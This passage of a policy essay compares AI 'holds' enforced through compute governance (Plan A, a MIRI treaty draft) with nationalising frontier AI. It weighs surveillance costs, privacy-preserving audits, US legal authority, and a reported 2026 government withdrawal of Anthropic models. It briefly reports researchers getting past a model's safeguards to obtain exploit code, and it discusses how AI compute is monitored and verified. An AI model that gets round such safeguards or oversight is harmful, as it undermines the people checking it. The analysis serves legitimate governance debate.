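| Consumer computing at about twice its present level | Buyers of ordinary computers | A tax, or chips that cannot train AI |

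The last row comes from Plan A. Scott Alexander, who worked on the plan, defends it in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble secretly. The plan would therefore leave consumer devices alone unless they seemed likely to reach twice their present level, which at current growth rates would happen in the mid-2030s.

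It's unclear how a redesigned chip would work. Graphics and AI use much the same arithmetic, so a chip that was bad at one might also be bad at the other.

Alexander's estimate also holds only if frontier training keeps needing about as much compute as it does now. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and his co-authors at MIRI assume, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to one H100 in two and a half years. A top gaming card has perhaps a fifth of an H100's computing power, so the limit would reach gaming computers after about four years, or two at Epoch AI's tenfold rate.

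The MIRI paper doubts that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and considers it morally undesirable to try. It proposes restricting research mainly so that the thresholds don't have to fall low enough to cover those computers. In effect, the plan limits the freedom of some researchers so that governments don't have to monitor everyone else's computers.

Consolidation would involve the same choice. A single project has to stop outsiders from building frontier AI, so as methods improved, its government would have to restrict research or monitor smaller and smaller computers.

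### What developers would lose

Under compute governance, developers would keep their companies but would have to let inspectors in. In a deal between the United States and China, many of those inspectors would probably work for the rival government. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In two-party agreements, 58 of the 61 mechanisms had one party inspecting the other. Agreements among three or more parties used a treaty body or an outside organisation for almost half of their mechanisms. An American developer could reasonably worry that Chinese inspectors would take its methods back to China.

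Plan A reduces this worry by making most of the methods public. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this openness the "beating heart" of the plan, and *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* accepts that it would greatly reduce AI companies' profits. A company could keep its trained models private, but any rival with as much compute could use the published research to build something comparable. For a company whose main advantage is its methods, having to publish them comes close to confiscation.

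Under consolidation, owners would lose the company itself. In *AI 2027*, the merged companies' leaders accept token payments, but a real American government would probably have to pay much more. The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, whereas owners usually get nothing when a regulation only makes their business less profitable. Some shareholders might therefore do better under nationalization than under Plan A, but founders who want to keep running their companies would not.

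A hold doesn't have to require companies to publish their research. If they could keep it private and inspectors saw very little of it, developers would give up much less under compute governance than in a merger.

### Chip owners and customers

Plan A would require companies that buy AI chips to register with the government, submit to inspections and get permission before reselling them. Eventually the chips would carry software that let either the United States or China halt them. Chip owners outside the frontier companies would probably face similar rules under a single project, because the government running it would also have to know where the chips were.

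Cloud customers would have to prove who they are, as bank customers already do. Inspectors might also have to read samples of customer traffic, because a developer could disguise its own research as that traffic. This would be a much greater burden on customers, since it would expose what they use AI for.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the most specific complaint about intrusiveness. The review says that Plan A would put optical taps on nearly all AI use, making it technically easy for governments to read the traffic as plain text. By the 2030s, that could include business plans, engineering designs and political strategy. The plan offers some consumers "zero data retention", meaning the company keeps no record of their conversations. But the review says the plan would limit the guaranteed version to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide and to fairly weak models. Another 100 million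 could offer zero retention on a probabilistic basis, and up to 100 billion would not offer it at all. If the world used all of that capacity, about a millionth would have the full guarantee.

One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work "OK" with a much larger private share. This is a big concession, since it suggests that a hold doesn't need most of the exposure. In practice, though, a company has to store its customers' conversations or be able to reproduce them so that inspectors can re-run random samples, and a promise to keep nothing would remove the evidence inspectors need.

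A single government-run project would receive its customers' conversations directly, so it could read them without intercepting them. Customers who disliked its privacy terms, or whom it refused to serve, would have no other frontier supplier. The project could avoid this by selling nothing to the public, but then nobody outside it could use its models. Compute governance involves a similar trade-off, because a complete shutdown would leave inspectors with no conversations to read but would also stop people from using frontier AI. If a hold let people keep using it, they would probably have more privacy with several private suppliers than with a single government project, as long as the monitoring equipment did not pass on what they wrote.

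### Researchers

The MIRI draft's limits on research, which governments would check partly through interviews, would fall on a fairly small group. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden work. Similar treaty text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would also place auditors inside some organisations. Article IX of that text gives as examples former AI research organisations and projects that are hard to distinguish from forbidden research. These audits could affect people who have never worked on a frontier model.

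A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post proposed stricter limits, under which only researchers with security clearances could access advanced AI methods and passing them on would be a serious crime. One of Plan A's authors was open to the idea if there were enough political support and a way to reduce the harm, but warned that restricting speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI.

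Some critics who accept limits on chips object to limits on research. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, a commentary on an earlier policy paper, describes hardware limits as by far the easiest to impose without overriding individual rights. It also supports FLOP thresholds because they apply equally to large companies and startups. But it strongly opposes the surveillance of engineers needed to restrict software or publication. A hold lasting many years would probably require those research limits too.

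Consolidation would probably intrude more on researchers than compute governance would. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report by Jeremie and Edouard Harris, treats personnel security and counterintelligence as major parts of a national project. If staff needed ordinary US security clearances, investigators would look into their finances, foreign contacts and drug use. Those clearances are normally open only to citizens, and many researchers at American AI companies are not citizens. Staff would still have to keep secrets after they left. Even without a ban on joining competitors, they could not do the same work elsewhere in the country, because no other employer could legally do it.

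A long hold would require much the same topic bans and interviews for outside researchers under a single project as under compute governance. Consolidation would mostly add clearances and secrecy for the project's own staff. Plans for a single project describe these burdens in much less detail than plans for compute governance do, which can make consolidation look milder than it would be.

### The dispute over surveillance

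Alexander wrote the essay on chip regulation because critics were calling Plan A "Orwellian". The essay compares the plan's rules to American controls on drugs such as Xanax, whose makers and sellers register with the government and accept inspections. The controls annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but Xanax is still cheap, and few people think the rules have made the country a police state. Alexander guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the cost of computing power falls about 30% a year. The rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance.

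This seems right for chip factories and large buyers, which are few and can afford the paperwork. The comparison with controlled drugs is less reassuring about data centers. A pharmacy that sells a controlled drug enters the sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult, and critics of Plan A fear a similar record of what people ask their AI.

Alexander replies that AI companies already monitor conversations. Before a user killed eight people in Canada, about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated whether to warn the authorities, and the company had banned the user's account. The case shows that customers have little privacy from the company, but giving governments regular access could still make a difference.

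The essay also lists controls that the Trump administration adopted in January 2026 with little protest. They include identity checks on chip buyers and their customers, and independent laboratory tests of the chips. But these were conditions for selling certain chips to China, while Plan A's rules would also apply to data centers that serve Americans.

Alexander accepts one "genuine cost to freedom". After 2030, Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Nobody would search people's computers for older models, but people who wanted a newer one would have to use a monitored data center, which makes the privacy of those data centers more important. Alexander also worries that a government might adopt this ban without the rules meant to spread access to AI research.

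Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks Plan A would give states the tools for repression. Its monitoring could catch a country cheating on the agreement, but Krier sees little in it to stop a government from abusing its own power. Plan A's answer is that the US government can already see into data centers if it wants to, and can take over companies under the Defense Production Act. Plan A argues that the monitoring taps would spread power by letting the public and other countries see what the US government can see.

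I find this only partly convincing. Demanding records from one company at a time takes effort and usually leaves a trail, whereas permanent taps could make it easy to watch everyone. Telephone and internet companies already use similar equipment for legal wiretaps. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* mentions one such device in use at about 100 American service providers. Whether a tap protects privacy depends on what it sends out and who can change that.

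Ramez Naam, a writer quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, says the plan violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. This objection is weak against registering chip factories but much stronger against banning research topics or reading customers' traffic.

The MIRI team concedes that a government could misuse its proposed agreement to track researchers or control AI infrastructure. It argues that the present course is more dangerous because one to ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. Multilateral oversight, narrow legal powers and transparency could reduce the risk of abuse under the agreement.

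The MIRI argument is much stronger if superintelligence is close. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would side with the critics if AI were sure to remain a normal technology, and would be closer to Plan A if superintelligence were sure to arrive by 2030. He doesn't know which to expect, and suggests agreeing in advance on events that would justify a slowdown. The MIRI argument also compares controls with no controls, while people who have already decided on a hold have to choose between two kinds of control. Of the two, a single project would leave the existing frontier models in fewer hands.

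### Audits that reveal less

Better auditing technology could remove some of these burdens. According to Lawfare, engineers can write code that keeps no memory of what it inspects, which no human inspector can promise. Network taps that pass on only hashes, like those in *If you can't trust then verify* and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), would keep the traffic inside the building.

If an AI reads the sampled conversations in place of a person, restricting its answers can limit what it reveals. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes an AI auditor that examines private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A choice among four answers carries at most two bits of information, so 1,000 answers could reveal no more than 250 bytes. But even one answer could be valuable if it revealed whether a company used a particular training method. Both sides would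 have to agree on which questions the auditor would be allowed to answer.

Rowstron relies on trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip meant to hide data even from the machine's owner. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, says these could protect users' privacy but it is unclear whether their security assumptions are acceptable. Rival governments would have particular reason to doubt those assumptions. The working draft relies instead on agreement between computers that each side supplies. A computer could still leak one bit by deliberately disagreeing, so the draft would limit the number of such faults.

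Some checks can be done without reading any conversations. The draft describes a demonstration in which an AI inspector used readings such as power, memory use and temperature to distinguish training from inference and estimate a model's size. This protects customers well, but it can't show whether someone is using a permitted model for forbidden research.

Zero-knowledge proofs would reveal even less, but they still require a lot of computation. One system took about an hour on 128 processor cores, with a terabyte of memory, to produce a proof for a model with only 81 million parameters. Standard systems hide a model's parameters but reveal its design, which companies often want to keep secret. Newer work can hide the design too, but only for a type of network used mainly for images.

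Lawfare says privacy-preserving verification is already possible for AI, while Harack expects verification of data centers to be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. These views are compatible, since many of the methods exist but a complete system does not. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how features built into chips might also help by letting auditors evaluate a model without direct access to its parameters.

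These methods would protect companies and customers much more than researchers. An interviewer has to hear what a researcher is working on, and may remember it. The treaty text on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers researchers mainly legal protection. Article IX would keep as much sensitive information as possible out of the auditors' reports, and Article X would require the inspectorate to protect commercial secrets and provide confidential reporting channels. Researchers would have to trust officials to follow those rules, as would the staff of a single project.

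## Legitimacy compared

A hold that intruded on few people would still be illegitimate if officials had no right to impose it. The legitimacy of both compute governance and consolidation depends on whether the government has lawful authority, applies its rules equally, lets people contest its decisions, and has the consent of those affected. The sixth premise is true only if compute governance does about as well as consolidation on these tests.

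### What US law allows without Congress

American presidents have broad powers over exports, narrower ones over defence production, and very few over private research inside the country. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or before an American company shares controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States. These powers would be much harder to use against a company that trained a model in Texas with American staff and kept it there. The act also exempts most export control decisions from the usual public comment and court review, so a company that objects has few ways to challenge them.

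Emergency powers have a similar limit. Under a 1977 law, a president who declares an emergency can block transactions, but only those in which a foreign country or foreign citizen has an interest.

The Defense Production Act reaches further into the domestic economy. It lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers' and allocate scarce materials and facilities for national defence. In a 2023 order, President Biden used the act's information-gathering powers to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but Trump later revoked the order. A president might try to use the allocation power to move chips from one company to another, as in *AI 2027*. Using it to keep chips idle would be harder to justify under the act. The original 1950 act also let presidents requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse, so the act is a weak basis for the confiscation that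 Ackerman wants.

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the Commerce Department to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do so. A president who forced AI companies to merge would face the same objection, and mandatory licences for training runs might be almost as vulnerable to it. J. Benton Heath, writing in Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the courts would stop mandatory licensing unless it was based on an existing statute or a new one.

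Nationalization would also need money from Congress, while limits on training would usually require no payment. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. With OpenAI at about $850 billion, fair compensation for these two companies alone could come to about $1.8 trillion.

Companies could merge by agreement without a new law. Federal law forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition, but federal agencies can choose not to sue. State governments could still do so. Antitrust law also affects companies that stay separate, since rivals who agree to stop developing a product risk being sued as a cartel. The Defense Production Act may help, because it lets the government sponsor some voluntary agreements and gives companies that follow them a defence against such suits.

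Limits on research would raise constitutional questions under either route. Congress could classify some AI research, as it did with nuclear research in the Atomic Energy Act. But the First Amendment protects research papers as speech, and courts are very reluctant to let the government block speech before publication. It is less clear whether a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, count as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that a licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections even if weights are not speech. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating models that anyone can download.

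| Measure | Could a president act without Congress? |
|---|---|
| Restrict chip exports | Yes |
| Stop foreigners from using a model | Probably |
| Require licences for domestic training runs | Probably not |
| Set the shares of compute that companies spend on customers and safety | Doubtful |
| Allow companies to merge voluntarily | Mostly, by not suing |
| Force a merger or nationalize the companies | Almost certainly not |

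Lifland and colleagues accept that some of their proposals may need legislation from Congress, and an agency with the power to compel audits might need it too. A hold with a firm legal basis would therefore probably require a new statute under either route. The statute for compute governance would look more like ordinary regulation and cost much less.

### The American interventions of 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration took considerable control over the release of AI models without a new statute. An executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The NSA director would decide which models it covered, with the help of a classified test. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received the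 model, and work with officials to choose those partners.

The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence to develop or release a model. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using either version, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

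According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including several of its own weaker models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but if the tests are accurate, the order singled out one company for something its rivals' models could also do.

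Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests. On 26 June, in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), the Commerce Department let Mythos return to "certain trusted partners". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models, lend them technical staff and provide computing power for government testing.

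OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day that Mythos partly returned. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the launch included only about 20 partners, each of which the government had to approve. OpenAI said it had limited the launch at the government's request and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch about two weeks later.

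The government has not published the June order to Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says it was most likely an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence because its activity may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The Commerce Department often sends them to chip companies about particular foreign customers, but an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

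The administration finished its voluntary framework around the start of August but kept it secret. Officials briefed leading AI companies in private, according to Techdirt, citing Axios. The framework will reportedly leave out open models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the public still could not read the framework.

By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act, a suit Allen (2026) describes for the nonprofit in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government then declined to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026)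 reports that on 30 October the government withheld all 60 pages it had found, including the seven-page framework. The nonprofit had also asked for any records identifying the framework's legal authority.

### Licensing without published rules

Conner's October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. It is still unclear which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether a developer that joins can share models with foreign governments.

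Conner makes the full argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Conner argues that no single step created a licence, but the order to Anthropic made every later request look like a threat. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks after it saw a competitor lose its best models. Conner accepts that the government may have had good reason to act against Mythos, but objects that it acted in secret and without explicit authority from Congress. A president could use the same power to give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other.

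Conner would clarify the power rather than abolish it. Congress could let the president restrict a model temporarily if the government disclosed the decision, companies could challenge it in court, and perhaps Congress could overrule it.

Some people on the right have similar complaints. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises a harsher suspicion, that officials cared less about the model than about hurting a company they disliked. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in February, after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Amodei had also reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. This history makes retaliation plausible,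 but the government has disclosed too little for outsiders to tell whether that was the motive.

The episode suggests that a government can enforce a hold, but it raises doubts about whether the hold would be legitimate. The government got two models off the market within days of their release without owning anything. But the legal basis was uncertain, the company had little chance to contest the order, and nobody can check whether officials would have treated a rival the same way.

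The episode is weaker evidence against compute governance in particular. Officials used a flexible national security power to restrict who could use a model, whereas most compute rules would set a limit in advance and apply it to training or research. The public also knows about the episode largely because Anthropic and OpenAI announced what the government had asked of them. If the state had owned the only project, it could have withdrawn the same models, or kept them for itself, without telling anyone.

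### Equal treatment

Lifland and colleagues argue that, under a hostile government, numerical limits on compute are safer than judgments about risk. If every frontier company must spend the same share of its compute on customers, a president cannot use the rule to punish one company, whereas a biased risk assessor could do so through a risk judgment.

This seems right about blatant favouritism, but a rule with the same wording for everyone can still affect companies very differently. Suppose two companies each have 100,000 chips, and a rule requires at least 70% of the chips a company runs to serve customers. If the first company has enough customers for 70,000 chips, it can run all of its hardware. If the second has customers for only 21,000, it can run 30,000 chips and has to leave the rest idle. An official who disliked the second company could push for a higher percentage without naming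 it.

A rule that applies equally to all companies also protects them only if it replaces the government's other powers. As long as the Commerce Department can send private letters under export law, it can still single out a company that has obeyed every limit on compute. A statute establishing a hold would therefore need to say when officials may depart from the equal rule, and let a court check whether they had a good reason.

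Critics also say that regulation favours incumbents, which can afford lawyers and auditors that a new company cannot. The usual reply is that small developers fall below the thresholds, which is a good answer if the thresholds are high. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost roughly $174 million, and a company that can afford that can probably afford a compliance team.

At the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same calculation gives only $1.7 million, which many start-ups and some university laboratories could raise. A long hold would have to lower its thresholds as methods improved, so the reply would weaken over time. A hold also keeps newcomers from overtaking the leaders, even if compliance costs them nothing, because nobody is allowed to build a better model.

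The leading companies are already helping to write the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI to put state laws such as California's into federal law and then override the states. The proposal would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing frontier models. OpenAI may prefer one national standard, but a company that drafts its own regulation can leave out the rules it would find most inconvenient.

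Anthropic has offered computing power for government testing, which requires a lot of hardware. Regulators may find it harder to be strict with a company that supplies their hardware. Public funding for the regulator's own chips would reduce this risk.

Consolidation would not solve either problem. The government would have to choose one company's managers and methods to build the project around, which would help that company more than any threshold could. After the merger, the project would have no competitors to complain about special treatment. The joint committee of executives and officials in *AI 2027* comes close to formalizing capture.

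### One regulator or one owner

A regulator strong enough to enforce a hold would be powerful even if it treated everyone equally. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei proposes one way to limit such power. Amodei wants the United States to regulate frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent testers would have to examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If they found unacceptable risks, the government could block the model's release or reverse it.

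The veto would apply only to those four dangers, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Anthropic has promised substantial funding to support its version of the proposal, so it too is trying to shape the rules that will govern it.

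The proposal would improve on the secret orders of 2026, because companies would know what the government was looking for. It would not enforce a hold, since a developer could keep training and using a blocked model internally. It would also rely on judgments about risk, which Lifland and colleagues think are the kind a hostile government could most easily abuse. Amodei accepts that more aggressive measures may become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but thinks it is too early to design them.

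Other writers would give the government less power than this. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries that officials could hold up models to extract political concessions, for instance by asking a company to explain why its model's output conflicted with federal policy. It prefers voluntary testing by CAISI, which Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted since 2024. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argued in 2023 that a worldwide authority over AI would be unwise and unlikely to work.

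These objections are a good reason to limit what a regulator may ask for. But voluntary testing is not much help to someone who has already decided on a hold, because the developer with the most to gain from cheating could decline to take part. The objections also apply more strongly to public ownership. A government that owns the developer can instruct staff to make a model favour its views, whereas a regulator has to pressure a company, which can refuse, sue or tell the press.

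In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused two military uses of its models and suffered consequences, but the refusal was public and the government had to fight over it in court. In a state project, the government would make that decision from the start. Individual employees might object or resign, but they would have much less bargaining power than a company worth nearly a trillion dollars.

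Supporters of public ownership can reply that private control is hardly democratic either. Nobody elected the executives who now decide how to build these systems, and shareholders expect them to make money. Most people cannot remove the head of an AI company the way voters can remove a government. Senator Sanders's public fund would at least give Americans a vote in the leading companies.

This is a serious argument, but it depends on voters and legislators knowing what the project is doing. A government that withholds every page about a voluntary testing scheme would probably be even more secretive about its own project. Congress could require public reports and independent inspectors for either the project or a regulator. The regulator would still be easier to hold in check because it could stop frontier models but not build or use them. With only a regulator, a president who wanted to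 misuse AI would need a company's help, while the head of a state project would already have the models, chips and staff.

Compute governance loses much of its advantage in legitimacy if the regulator can also read customers' traffic or choose which companies receive chips. A law could divide the regulator's powers, for instance by having one agency set the compute ceiling, outside auditors check compliance, and courts approve a shutdown or review it soon afterwards. This would slow enforcement a little, but it would prevent any single official from using control over compute against a political opponent.

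### Public consent

The American public seems fairly willing to accept slower AI development. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. A poll the same year by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found that 64% did not want superhuman AI built until it was shown to be safe, or ever. In October 2026, an AP-NORC poll found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast.

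These results show more support for rules and caution than for any particular way to enforce them. People might feel differently about a ten-year hold if it raised prices or kept a promising medical tool off the market. Opinion on nationalization is also hard to infer from polls about the speed of AI development, because someone who wants a slowdown may not trust the government to own AI. People may also want a share of the profits without wanting a slowdown.

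The companies' consent is ambiguous. Their employees asked for ways to pace AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed that request. But Anthropic made its promises to the government while officials were deciding whether to let it sell its best model, and OpenAI said publicly that it disliked the process it had agreed to. Anthropic has asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, so it might well accept a published rule more willingly than another private order.

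People outside the United States had even less say. The June order was aimed at them, and those who used Fable lost access with almost no warning. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the episode as part of a shift in which decisions about access to frontier models move out of open politics. A merger of American companies would leave foreigners just as dependent on Washington. A treaty on compute could give other governments a vote, although a deal negotiated only by the United States and China would still exclude most of the world.

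Britain has proposed a wider forum, the G20, which includes the United States and China as well as many countries that train no frontier models. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

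A compact on those subjects would not create a hold, because none of them sets a limit on capability or compute. But governments that had already agreed on independent checks might find it easier to add a ceiling later. To get similar consent for a single project, the United States would have to share control of it, a much larger concession than accepting common rules.
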